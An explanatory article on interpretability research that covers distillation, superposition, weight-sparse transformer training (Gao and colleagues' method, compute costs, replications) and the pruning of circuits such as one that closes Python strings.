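# Distilling dense neural networks into weight-sparse or modular students for interpretability

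## What a readable student network is for

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights, example by example, until the function's outputs come close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the procedure the trained network uses to get from input to output, and it is not apparent from a list of the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover this procedure from the network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) contrasts it with behavioural study, which treats the network as a black box and examines only its inputs and outputs.

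One approach to interpreting a trained network, the teacher, is to leave it unchanged and train a second network, the student, to reproduce it. The teacher is dense, meaning that nearly all its weights are nonzero. The student should be easier for people to read, either because it is weight-sparse, meaning that nearly all its weights are exactly zero, or because it consists of separate modules, each with its own function and few connections to the rest. However, a person who understands the student may have learned nothing about the teacher except what it outputs.

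### Weights, neurons, the residual stream and attention

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common one, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input.

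Most language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. In between, each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and one coordinate of that vector is a channel. Every layer consists of two sublayers, an attention block and a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each sublayer computes something from the stream and adds its result back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer turns the vector h into h″ like this:

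h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier sublayers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information to each other through it.

The MLP processes each token's vector separately, while attention moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head uses the residual stream to compute a query for the current token and a key for every token it can draw on. Tokens whose keys match the query better get a larger share. The head then mixes the tokens' values, which are also computed from the stream, in proportion to those shares and adds the result to the current token's vector. In a model of computer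 code, for instance, a head can copy the type of an opening quotation mark to the place where the string has to close.

The residual stream is hard to read for two reasons. First, it has far fewer channels than there are neurons whose results it must carry. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has channels. Second, nothing ties a channel to a particular meaning. Rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix that touches it to compensate, gives a model with identical behaviour and entirely different channels.

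### Superposition

Neurons are a more promising place to look for concepts, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which distinguishes their directions from others in the activation space. Ideally each neuron would represent one concept, but many respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

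*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can work in very small networks. The model compresses a list x of concept strengths into a shorter list of neuron values, then approximates the original list as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. With three equally important and equally rare concepts, A, B and C, and only two neurons, the best arrangement gives each concept a direction in the plane of the two neurons, pointing to a different corner of an equilateral triangle. With b at zero, the arithmetic is as follows.

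| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered strengths of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three concepts is present, the network recovers it perfectly, because the other two produce negative sums and the ReLU sets them to zero. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Whether this scheme is worthwhile depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose the concepts occur independently. If each is present in 1% of inputs, exactly one is present in about 3% of inputs and two or more in about 0.03%. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more are present in half of inputs. Elhage and colleagues found a similar dependence when they trained a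 model with two units on five concepts of varying importance. When every concept was always present, the model kept only the two most important. When each was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Neuron 1 in the table responds to all three concepts, and any weight leaving it affects how the network handles all three, so both its activity and its outgoing weights are hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear" how far their toy results carry over to real networks. But they also hypothesize that the networks people train may be noisy simulations of larger, very sparse ones, and this hypothesis is behind much of the work on readable students. If it is right, one might train the larger sparse network directly and interpret it.

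### Distillation

Distillation trains a student on a teacher's output probabilities, either instead of the correct answers or alongside them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They preferred probabilities because the ones a teacher gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. The label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information.

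A network's last step produces a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Write vᵢ for the teacher's logits and zᵢ for the student's. The probabilities are

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T) for the teacher, and qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) for the student.

T is the temperature, normally 1. The training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is a weighted average of two terms:

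L = (1 − λ) · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + λ · (−log q*)

q* is the student's probability for the correct answer at temperature 1, and λ is small. The first term is the cross-entropy between teacher and student. It equals the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. The term is therefore smallest exactly when the two distributions match. The factor T² compensates for the first term's gradients, which shrink as 1/T² when the temperature rises.

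Raising the temperature makes small probabilities matter more in the loss. Suppose a teacher network is given a handwritten 2 and assigns a probability of one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7. At temperature 1, both are so close to zero that they barely affect the loss. At temperature 20, if those were the only three classes, the probabilities of 2, 3 and 7 would be roughly 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19, large enough for the student to learn from.

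On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained to match the large one at temperature 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one constant, the student still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. So distillation can transfer a good deal of behaviour, including behaviour on kinds of input that the student's training set lacks. It does so without using the teacher's internals, since the loss above contains no teacher weights or activations. Hinton and colleagues recommend thinking of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular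 set of weights.

Researchers were making readable copies of networks well before 2015. In the early 1990s several groups extracted rules from trained networks, usually by methods that needed a special architecture or assumed that each hidden neuron behaves like an on/off switch. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, dropped those requirements. Their algorithm, TREPAN, generates inputs, records how the network classifies them and grows a decision tree from the results, with at most 15 internal nodes in their experiments. They also measured fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network agree, and got between 85.7% and 95.9% on four data sets. Distillation was developed for a different purpose, to produce small models that need little compute, and Hinton and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators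 with an earlier version. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, combined the two approaches by using a network's probabilities to train a tree whose branching is probabilistic. On MNIST such a tree reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% when trained with the network's probabilities, compared with 99.21% for the network. A later theoretical paper, *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024), uses the network's internal structure as well as its answers to extract a decision tree in polynomial time.

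### Sparse weights, sparse activations, modules

Frosst and Hinton made their student readable by making it a decision tree. Students that remain neural networks need another source of readability, such as weight sparsity or activation sparsity. In a weight-sparse network, most connections are absent. For example, a dense block of weights joining 1,000 channels to 4,000 neurons has four million entries. If only one in a thousand is kept, each neuron has on average one connection to trace. In an activation-sparse network, few units are active on any given input, however many connections each unit has. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations in terms of a large dictionary of units, are the best-known example, and their weights are usually dense.

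Modularity describes how a network's connections or activity are grouped. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input through only a few of its many sub-networks, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, class it as weight-dense because almost all the weights inside those sub-networks are nonzero. Their own transformers, trained at OpenAI, are weight-sparse. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, while one activation in four may be. Modularity and weight sparsity can also be combined. Gao and colleagues suggest that switching whole experts on and off might let a model keep more nonzero weights without returning to superposition, since no single input would use them all.

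### How far a student can agree with its teacher

The weakest claim is that the student's outputs match the teacher's on the inputs tested, either exactly or with a KL divergence close to zero. TREPAN's fidelity is a coarse version of this, since it compares only the predicted class. Matching outputs provably does not guarantee that the student uses the teacher's mechanism. Frosst and Hinton wrote that their tree mimics the network's function but "works in a completely different way".

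A stronger claim is that the two networks' activations match at the layer boundaries. Their residual streams usually differ in width and their channels aren't aligned, so comparing them requires a translation. Gao and colleagues train a translator, which they call a bridge, before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that predicts the student's activations from the teacher's and a decoder that does the reverse. If the predictions are good, the networks agree at many intermediate points as well as at the output. But good predictions don't show what each sublayer does between two boundaries, and the encoder may also use information in the teacher's activations that the teacher's later layers never use.

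Mechanistic correspondence rules out the second possibility by requiring matching interventions to have matching effects. Suppose a channel in the student holds the type of the opening quotation mark, and flipping it makes the student close the string with the other mark. Translating that change into the teacher's activations should make the teacher switch too. If a change doesn't affect the student's output, its translation shouldn't affect the teacher's. This test is far more demanding because the match has to hold even for states that neither network would reach without intervention.

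### From a description back to the teacher

Studying a student network produces an explanation such as "the model records the type of the opening quote and copies it to the end of the string". Three links connect that explanation to the teacher, and any of them can fail.

The explanation has to be true of the circuit, the small set of nodes (neurons, attention channels, reads from and writes to the residual stream) and edges (nonzero weights between them) thought to perform the task. People label a node by looking at when it is active, and a label can fit the examples they looked at but fail on others. Gao and colleagues checked their labels by patching, which means overwriting a node's activation and seeing whether the output changes as the label predicts. Even so, some of their nodes had a single clear meaning only on the task being studied, not across the whole training distribution. Barez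 and colleagues see this as a general problem, because published work tends to focus more on whether explanations are understandable than on whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive ones.

The circuit must also be what the student actually uses. The usual test is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with its average or with zero. A circuit is sufficient if the student still performs the task with everything outside it ablated, and necessary if ablating it ruins performance. Gao and colleagues found circuits that passed both tests, but they call mean ablation "not a perfect measure of faithfulness" and want some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Their caution seems right, since networks often have redundant pathways and, according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains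 60–80% of behavioural variance.

Whether the link from student to teacher matters depends on what the student is for. Frosst and Hinton did not need the link because they meant their tree to replace the network, so people would inspect the same model that makes the decisions. Weight-sparse transformers are not a practical replacement for dense models. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of dense models of comparable ability, and do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems. Dense networks will therefore stay in use, and interpreting the student is of practical value only if the findings also apply to them. Gao and colleagues' direct evidence that they do comes from two tasks on one four-layer dense model, and they describe it as preliminary.

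## Training a transformer with almost all its weights at zero

In a paper published in November 2025 that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gao and colleagues trained most of their weight-sparse transformers without a teacher, as ordinary language models that predict the next token of Python code. When they later coupled a sparse student to a dense model, they kept this training and added loss terms for the bridges. The basic recipe therefore largely determines how readable a student can be and how much compute it takes to train.

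### One training step

In each training step, the algorithm measures the model's loss on a batch of text and computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves each weight a little way against its gradient, and the learning rate, η, sets how far. Gao and colleagues use AdamW, a standard optimizer that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square. With their settings, and leaving out a correction that matters only in the first steps, the update is

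m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²

W ← W − η · ( m / (√v + 0.1) + 0.1 W )

The averages m and v are the weight's moments. The last term, 0.1 W, is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero.

To make the weights sparse, the algorithm adds one operation after each AdamW step. It keeps the same fraction of entries in every matrix, choosing those largest in magnitude, and sets the rest to exactly zero. This rule also covers token embeddings and biases, so the researchers can fix L0, the number of nonzero weights, in advance.

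Suppose a matrix connects four channels to three neurons and may keep four of its twelve weights. We use η = 0.2, which is far too large for real training but gives readable numbers. If we ignore weight decay and assume that each gradient has stayed constant long enough for m and v to settle at g and g², each weight moves by −0.2 · g / (|g| + 0.1).

| Neuron | Weights before | Gradients | After AdamW | After keeping the four largest |
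|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0, 0, −0.22 | 0.10, −0.40, 0, −0.30 | 0.40, 0.16, 0, −0.07 | 0.40, 0.16, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0.80, 0, 0 | 0.025, −0.10, 0.10, 0 | −0.04, 0.90, −0.10, 0 | 0, 0.90, −0.10, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0.15, 0 | 0, 0, 0.10, −0.025 | 0, 0, 0.05, 0.04 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron A has dropped its connection to the fourth channel and gained one to the second. This is possible because Gao and colleagues leave the gradients and moments dense, so the optimizer keeps computing updates for absent connections. Gaining a connection is still hard, because its weight must grow from zero past the weakest surviving weight in a single step, or the algorithm resets it to zero.

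The 0.1 in the denominator also makes connections that barely affect the loss less likely to displace useful ones. AdamW normally uses a value close to zero there, which would move any weight with a steady gradient by the full 0.2, however small the gradient. With 0.1, neuron C's fourth weight, whose gradient is only 0.025, moves by 0.04.

Neuron C has lost its only incoming weight. If it loses its outgoing weights too, it may never recover, because the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights passes through its outgoing ones, and the gradient for the outgoing weights is proportional to the neuron's activation. To make such dead neurons rarer, Gao and colleagues keep at least four nonzero weights for each neuron and attention channel. In the example, a minimum of one would keep C's 0.05 and remove B's −0.10 instead. Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use the rule again, since it makes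 the loss worse and may keep useless neurons alive. Many neurons still die, which they list as one of the method's inefficiencies.

They also clip the gradient, scaling it down whenever its root-mean-square exceeds 1, and found this essential for stable training.

### Getting down to one weight in a thousand

The model starts out dense. Over the first half of training, the algorithm linearly lowers the fraction of weights it keeps from 100% to the target. This is called annealing. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues found it better to anneal over 80% of training.

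Gao and colleagues found that a smaller L0 needs a larger learning rate, so they multiply the ordinary schedule, which rises over the first 1% of training and later decays, by 1/√L0. For a target L0 of one in a thousand, half the weights remain a quarter of the way through training, and the factor is only 1.4. At 45% of training, a tenth of the weights remain and the factor is 3.2. It then climbs to 32 at the halfway point, where it stops rising. They call this the sharkfin schedule, after the shape of its curve. Without the factor, they got no benefit from annealing L0.

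Much of this is trial and error. They found a bug that made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse within a few steps in the middle of training, but kept the bug because fixing it made the models very slightly worse. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reimplemented the method and got a slightly lower loss by annealing exponentially, which removes most of the weights much earlier.

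Gao and colleagues also tried another method of making weights zero, proposed by Louizos and colleagues in 2018. It gives each weight a gate that is open or closed at random with a learned probability, and adds a penalty to the loss for the expected number of open gates. Under a strong penalty the model often closed all its gates and stopped learning, so Gao and colleagues had to limit the penalty. Even then, on a toy language task, the loss was slightly higher than with the keep-the-largest rule at every level of sparsity.

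### The architecture and the data

The models are close to GPT-2, a dense transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and read up to 256 tokens at a time. If their MLPs are four times as wide as the stream, as in GPT-2, they would have about 410 million weights. This is consistent with the 0.4 billion listed on the model page for OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, about 410,000 would be nonzero.

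Gao and colleagues make several changes to GPT-2 so that the trained model is easier to interpret. One is to the normalization that rescales the residual stream before each sublayer. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average over all channels before dividing by their spread. If four channels hold 3, 0, 0 and 1, LayerNorm turns them into 1.63, −0.82, −0.82 and 0, so the two empty channels now carry a signal and the channel that held 1 appears empty. They instead use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root-mean-square and gives 1.90, 0, 0 and 0.63, so channels at zero stay at zero. RMSNorm also lets them fold the normalization's learned weights into the neighbouring matrices without changing the number of nonzero entries.

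To make the activations sparse as well, Gao and colleagues apply AbsTopK at every node. This function keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero, so a read from 2,048 channels has at most 512 nonzero values. The limit does not apply to the residual stream, whose values are rarely exactly zero, although its activity becomes more concentrated in a few channels as the weights become sparser.

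Each attention head has only 16 channels. If the heads together span the width of the residual stream, as in GPT-2, each layer has 128 of them. Gao and colleagues suspect from anecdotal evidence that small heads are more likely to have a single meaning, but small heads run less efficiently.

One component, a bigram table, is fully dense. Gao and colleagues add it because storing which token tends to follow which in the sparse weights would use up much of the number of nonzero weights allowed. The table is a matrix with a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible next token, and the model adds the latest token's row to the final logits. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, ten times the 410,000 nonzero weights of the sparsest model of this size. It is still easy to interpret because each entry concerns only one pair of tokens.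 The table also lowers the loss.

Most of the models have no positional embeddings, which usually mark each token's position in the text, and the loss is about the same without them. In some earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues encoded position in extra channels that the model could read but not write to, and the attention heads had sparser activations with this change.

The training text is Python code generated by two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. Ten billion tokens are especially simple, repetitive code, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple part would make interesting circuits appear in smaller models, but didn't test this. Some of their smaller experiments use only the simple part. When they call one model more capable than another, they mean it is better at predicting synthetic Python.

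### Capability against circuit size

Gao and colleagues measure capability by pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. To measure interpretability, they prune the model to the smallest circuit that still reaches a fixed loss on each of 20 small Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, and take the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts. Lower is better for both measures.

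If the total number of weights stays fixed, lowering L0 makes the circuits smaller but the pretraining loss worse. Widening the model while keeping L0 the same improves both. Gao and colleagues report a 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models with equal pretraining loss, so the difference isn't a side effect of the sparse model being less capable.

It makes sense that width helps. With the same L0, a wider model can do anything a narrower one can by leaving its extra neurons unconnected, and it has more freedom in where to put its weights. Doubling the width roughly quadruples N, the number of possible weights. Recording which of these are nonzero takes on the order of L0 · log N bits, so each doubling of N adds about one bit per nonzero weight. Doubling the width at fixed L0 also halves the average number of connections to trace per neuron.

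Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. Gao and colleagues would eventually like to train a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-3, a dense model from 2020 with 175 billion weights. A nonzero weight in a sparse model may do more than a weight in a dense model, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

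Training on more text lowers the pretraining loss but generally makes the circuits larger, so it doesn't improve the trade-off between the two. Adding some activation sparsity to the weight sparsity improves this trade-off, but past a certain level, more makes it worse.

Circuit size is also only one measure of readability. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could work as an on/off switch, by replacing its activation with one of two fixed values and measuring the task loss. If a node passes, a person has to explain only when it is on, not how strongly. At a fixed total number of weights, models with fewer nonzero weights generally did worse on this test. The results were noisy, but they suggest that simplifying the wiring may move some of the complexity into the activation strengths.

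Drori's replication supports the main result with different data. The two-layer models were trained on two billion tokens of simple English stories. The three sparse models have between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, and the dense one has 1.4 million. On two tasks about matching pronouns to names, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends with a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori also argues that the pruned circuits can misrepresent the model, but this criticizes the pruning and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile.

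Circuit size depends on pruning, so a test that doesn't use pruning is useful. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights. They set one nonzero MLP weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions to identify those places. They tested the best function on new text by restoring the weight only where the function applied, then only where it did not. A weight passed if the first restoration undid at least 75% of the damage, the second undid at most 25%, and the function covered no more than half the text.

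Across ten new passages, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably. In a sparse model that Drori trained on stories, 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. This is good evidence that weight sparsity makes weights more meaningful, independently of pruning. However, most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that works. The test also puts dense models at a disadvantage, because they spread their computation so widely that removing any one weight seldom changes much.

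### Why it takes so much compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of comparable dense ones, for both training and use. The simplest reason is that a graphics processor (GPU) that stores a matrix in the ordinary way still multiplies by the zeros. A model with 410 million weights then takes the same compute to run whether all of them or only 410,000 are nonzero, while a dense model with the same loss can be much smaller.

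A program could skip the zeros, but GPUs are bad at this. Most of a GPU's arithmetic takes place in tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On NVIDIA's H100, they perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip, mainly the general-purpose CUDA cores, performs about 60 trillion. Tensor cores are fast because the data arrives in large contiguous blocks. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 of them, and the chip uses nearly all its memory bandwidth to move zeros.

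CUDA cores don't need blocks because they can pick out individual weights. Based on speed alone, they should overtake tensor cores once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that the crossover is below 1%, presumably because finding each weight also takes time. They argue that a chip designed for sparse matrices wouldn't close the gap, because it would need wiring from any place in memory to any arithmetic unit, which takes up room that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. They conclude that weight-sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient to multiply as dense ones.

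They also tried 2:4 sparsity, a compromise that recent NVIDIA tensor cores support. It requires at least two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero, which lets the tensor cores run up to twice as fast. The measured speedup was generally smaller than that, and was clearest when 1% to 50% of the weights were nonzero.

Training a weight-sparse model is harder to speed up than running it. Running the model and passing gradients back through it both involve multiplying sparse weights by dense activations or gradients, so a good sparse program could speed up both. But computing the gradient of the weights multiplies two dense matrices and produces a number for every weight, including those at zero. Only L0 of these numbers end up mattering, and which ones matter isn't known until the algorithm has updated the weights and picked the largest. AdamW's moments are also dense. Gao and colleagues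 tried keeping only the most important moments and found that training suffered noticeably.

Annealing limits the savings further. A linear schedule over the first half of training leaves about half the weights nonzero on average during that half and almost none afterwards, or about a quarter over the whole run. Even a perfect sparse program could therefore reduce the compute spent on multiplications by at most a factor of four. Drori's exponential schedule, with a target of one nonzero weight in 500, lowers the average to about 8%, which would allow a factor of about twelve. Gao and colleagues report a similar final loss with schedules that reach the target within the first few training steps, so this limit may be avoidable.

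Picking the largest entries is slow because the standard routine sorts them all. Gao and colleagues got large speedups by searching for the cutoff value instead. An approximate version caused trouble in some early experiments because it divided the matrix in a way that lined up with the rows, which imposed a pattern on the weights.

They did not end up training with sparse programs, because their optimization method was unsuited to them and rebuilding their code would have slowed the research. Part of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute therefore comes from unfinished engineering. Drori's code trains about three times faster than theirs. But their argument about chips implies that much of the increase will remain.

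### New GPU programs in 2026

Two 2026 papers report that sparsity can now speed up language models on NVIDIA's H100. Both describe the sparsity as unstructured, meaning that the zeros can fall anywhere, but neither greatly reduces the computing resources that weight-sparse transformers need.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices*, wrote a GPU program for multiplying matrices in which about half the weights are zero. They chose that level because it is about as far as one can prune an existing language model without ruining it. In figures they list for Meta's dense Llama 7B, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rises from 5.47 to 6.88 when a good pruning method removes half the weights, and to 68.8 when it removes 70%. They say theirs is the first program to beat dense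 multiplication at 50% sparsity on GPUs with fast memory like the H100's.

The new program is faster than dense multiplication when the model writes text one token at a time, because the GPU then spends most of its time loading weights, and a matrix with half its weights at zero loads faster. When the model reads a long prompt, it multiplies many tokens by the same weights at once, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the new program is the slower of the two. Training also processes many tokens at once. At high sparsity, the program has no advantage over an older one. Lu and colleagues tested 50% to 70% sparsity, while weight-sparse transformers have 99% or more of their weights at zero.

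Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and NVIDIA (2026) sped up training in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, but with dense weights. They added a mild penalty on activations, which left more than 99% of the MLP activations at zero with almost no loss of capability. When a neuron is inactive for a token, their code skips all of its weights together, which suits a GPU much better than skipping scattered single weights. A model with two billion weights ran 20.5% faster and trained 21.9% faster. Gao and colleagues' models keep up to a quarter of their activations nonzero, so there would be much less to skip, and a speedup of about a fifth would offset very little of the 100 to 1,000 times more compute that weight-sparse models need.

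OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests getting around the problem by developing more efficient training techniques or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues add that a sparse model coupled to a frontier model could be trained only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal, and would then need far less compute than one that covered everything the frontier model can do.

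## Reading circuits out of the sparse student

Even the sparsest of these models has hundreds of thousands of nonzero weights, far too many for a person to trace. Gao and colleagues therefore study one narrow behaviour at a time. They search for the smallest part of the model that still produces the behaviour when they freeze everything else, then explain that part by hand. The search is a kind of training, and it can find a part that produces the behaviour in a way that has little to do with how the model works.

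### The pruning algorithm

The behaviours come from 20 hand-written tasks. In each, the model reads some Python code and chooses between two next tokens. The examples come in pairs, one for each answer. In one task, a variable starts out as either a set or a string, and the model later has to follow its name with `.add` or `+=`. In another, it has to judge from a file's name whether the program opens the file for reading or writing.

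The algorithm can keep or remove any node. An 8-layer model with 2,048 channels has about 180,000 nodes if its attention heads together are as wide as the residual stream and its MLPs are four times as wide.

Each node i has a learned number τᵢ between −1 and 1, and a step function turns this number into a mask mᵢ:

mᵢ = 1 if τᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The algorithm then replaces the node's activation xᵢ with

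mᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) · x̄ᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is the node's average activation over the pretraining text. A node with a mask of 1 works as usual. A node with a mask of 0 outputs its average whatever the input, which is mean ablation. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token, so the algorithm can't keep a neuron on quotation marks and remove it elsewhere.

Training adjusts the τ values and leaves the model's weights alone. It minimizes

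task loss + c · Σᵢ mᵢ

The task loss measures how badly the pruned model predicts the right token, the sum is the number of nodes that remain, and c is the penalty per node. Gao and colleagues start their search for a good value of c at 0.0001. At that value, a node is worth keeping if removing it would raise the task loss by more than 0.0001.

The step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its true gradient would never change any τ. The algorithm therefore uses a surrogate gradient. It computes the outputs with the step function, but computes the gradients as if the mask were a smooth S-shaped curve, s = 1/(1 + exp(−τ)), whose slope is s(1 − s). At the initial settings, this slope stays between 0.20 and 0.25 over the full range of τ.

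Suppose that raising one node's mask would lower the task loss at a rate of 0.0003. Adding the penalty of 0.0001 makes the gradient −0.0002 times the slope, so training raises τ and the node stays. For a node whose rate is 0.00002, the penalty exceeds the benefit, so training lowers τ until it passes zero and the node is removed. Removed nodes still get a gradient, so a node can return if removing others makes it more useful.

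After training, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss, normally 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token, while guessing between two equally likely tokens would give 0.69. Because pruned models are often badly calibrated, the researchers also fit a scale and a shift for the final logits, though they say it is unclear whether this is "principled to do in general".

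The result depends on how thoroughly one searches. An automatic tuning program tries 256 settings of the pruning algorithm for each model and task, or 5,120 pruning runs for one model on all 20 tasks. Gao and colleagues report that the early runs are generally poor and the later ones much better. Learning the masks also yields much smaller circuits than the simpler method of ranking nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance.

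The algorithm prunes only nodes, and a circuit keeps every edge between the nodes that remain. The smallest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges. Gao and colleagues would prefer to prune edges directly. Their algorithm also leaves in a few nodes that make almost no difference, and they remove these by hand before interpreting a circuit.

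### What the sixteenfold difference measures

The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models held at every target loss that Gao and colleagues tried. Lower targets required more edges, but the researchers could make the circuits as accurate as they liked.

They also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit's nodes, and the model did very badly on the task.

A sparse model's circuits could have fewer edges simply because the model has fewer nonzero weights. If ten neurons read from 50 channels, a dense model has 500 edges between them, while a sparse model with four nonzero incoming weights per neuron has at most 40. This would make the sparse circuit easier to trace, but it would not show that the model had organized its computation differently.

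*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of image classifiers, suggests that the objection has some merit. Researchers removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, and the circuits for individual image classes then had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those of the dense network. But removing that many weights would shrink a circuit by factors of 3.3 and 10 even if its structure did not change. Among circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour equally well, those of the pruned network were slightly larger than those of the dense one.

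This may not carry over to Gao and colleagues' models, which are trained under the sparsity constraint and keep as few as one in a thousand weights. Drori's replication provides better evidence about them because it measured circuits by their number of nodes, and a dense model doesn't gain nodes just because its neurons have more connections. Drori's sparse models still had smaller circuits on the two pronoun tasks, so at least some of the difference seems to come from how the models compute.

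### The circuit that closes a string

Gao and colleagues fully interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The simplest closes a string with the matching quotation mark. In a line such as `print('hello`, the opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, `('`, and the model has to predict `')` rather than `")`. This circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

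At the opening quote, two neurons in the model's first MLP write to two channels of the residual stream. One channel detects quotes and is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other encodes the type and is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head computes its key from the detector channel and its value from the type channel. The query at the last token is positive and matches the key at the opening quote, so the head copies the quote type to the end of the string.

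| Token | Detector channel | Type channel | Share of the head's attention | Copied to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | positive | positive | nearly all | positive: close with `")` |
| `('` | positive | negative | nearly all | negative: close with `')` |
| other tokens | near zero | near zero | very little | almost nothing |

The softmax in the attention head makes the shares this lopsided. If the query-key score is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 99 other tokens, the opening quote gets exp(8) / (exp(8) + 99), or about 97% of the attention.

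Gao and colleagues' diagram treats the query as the same whatever the last token is. When they fixed it at a constant value throughout the pretraining text, the model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The constant is therefore a good simplification, accounting for about 82% of what the query contributes across all kinds of code.

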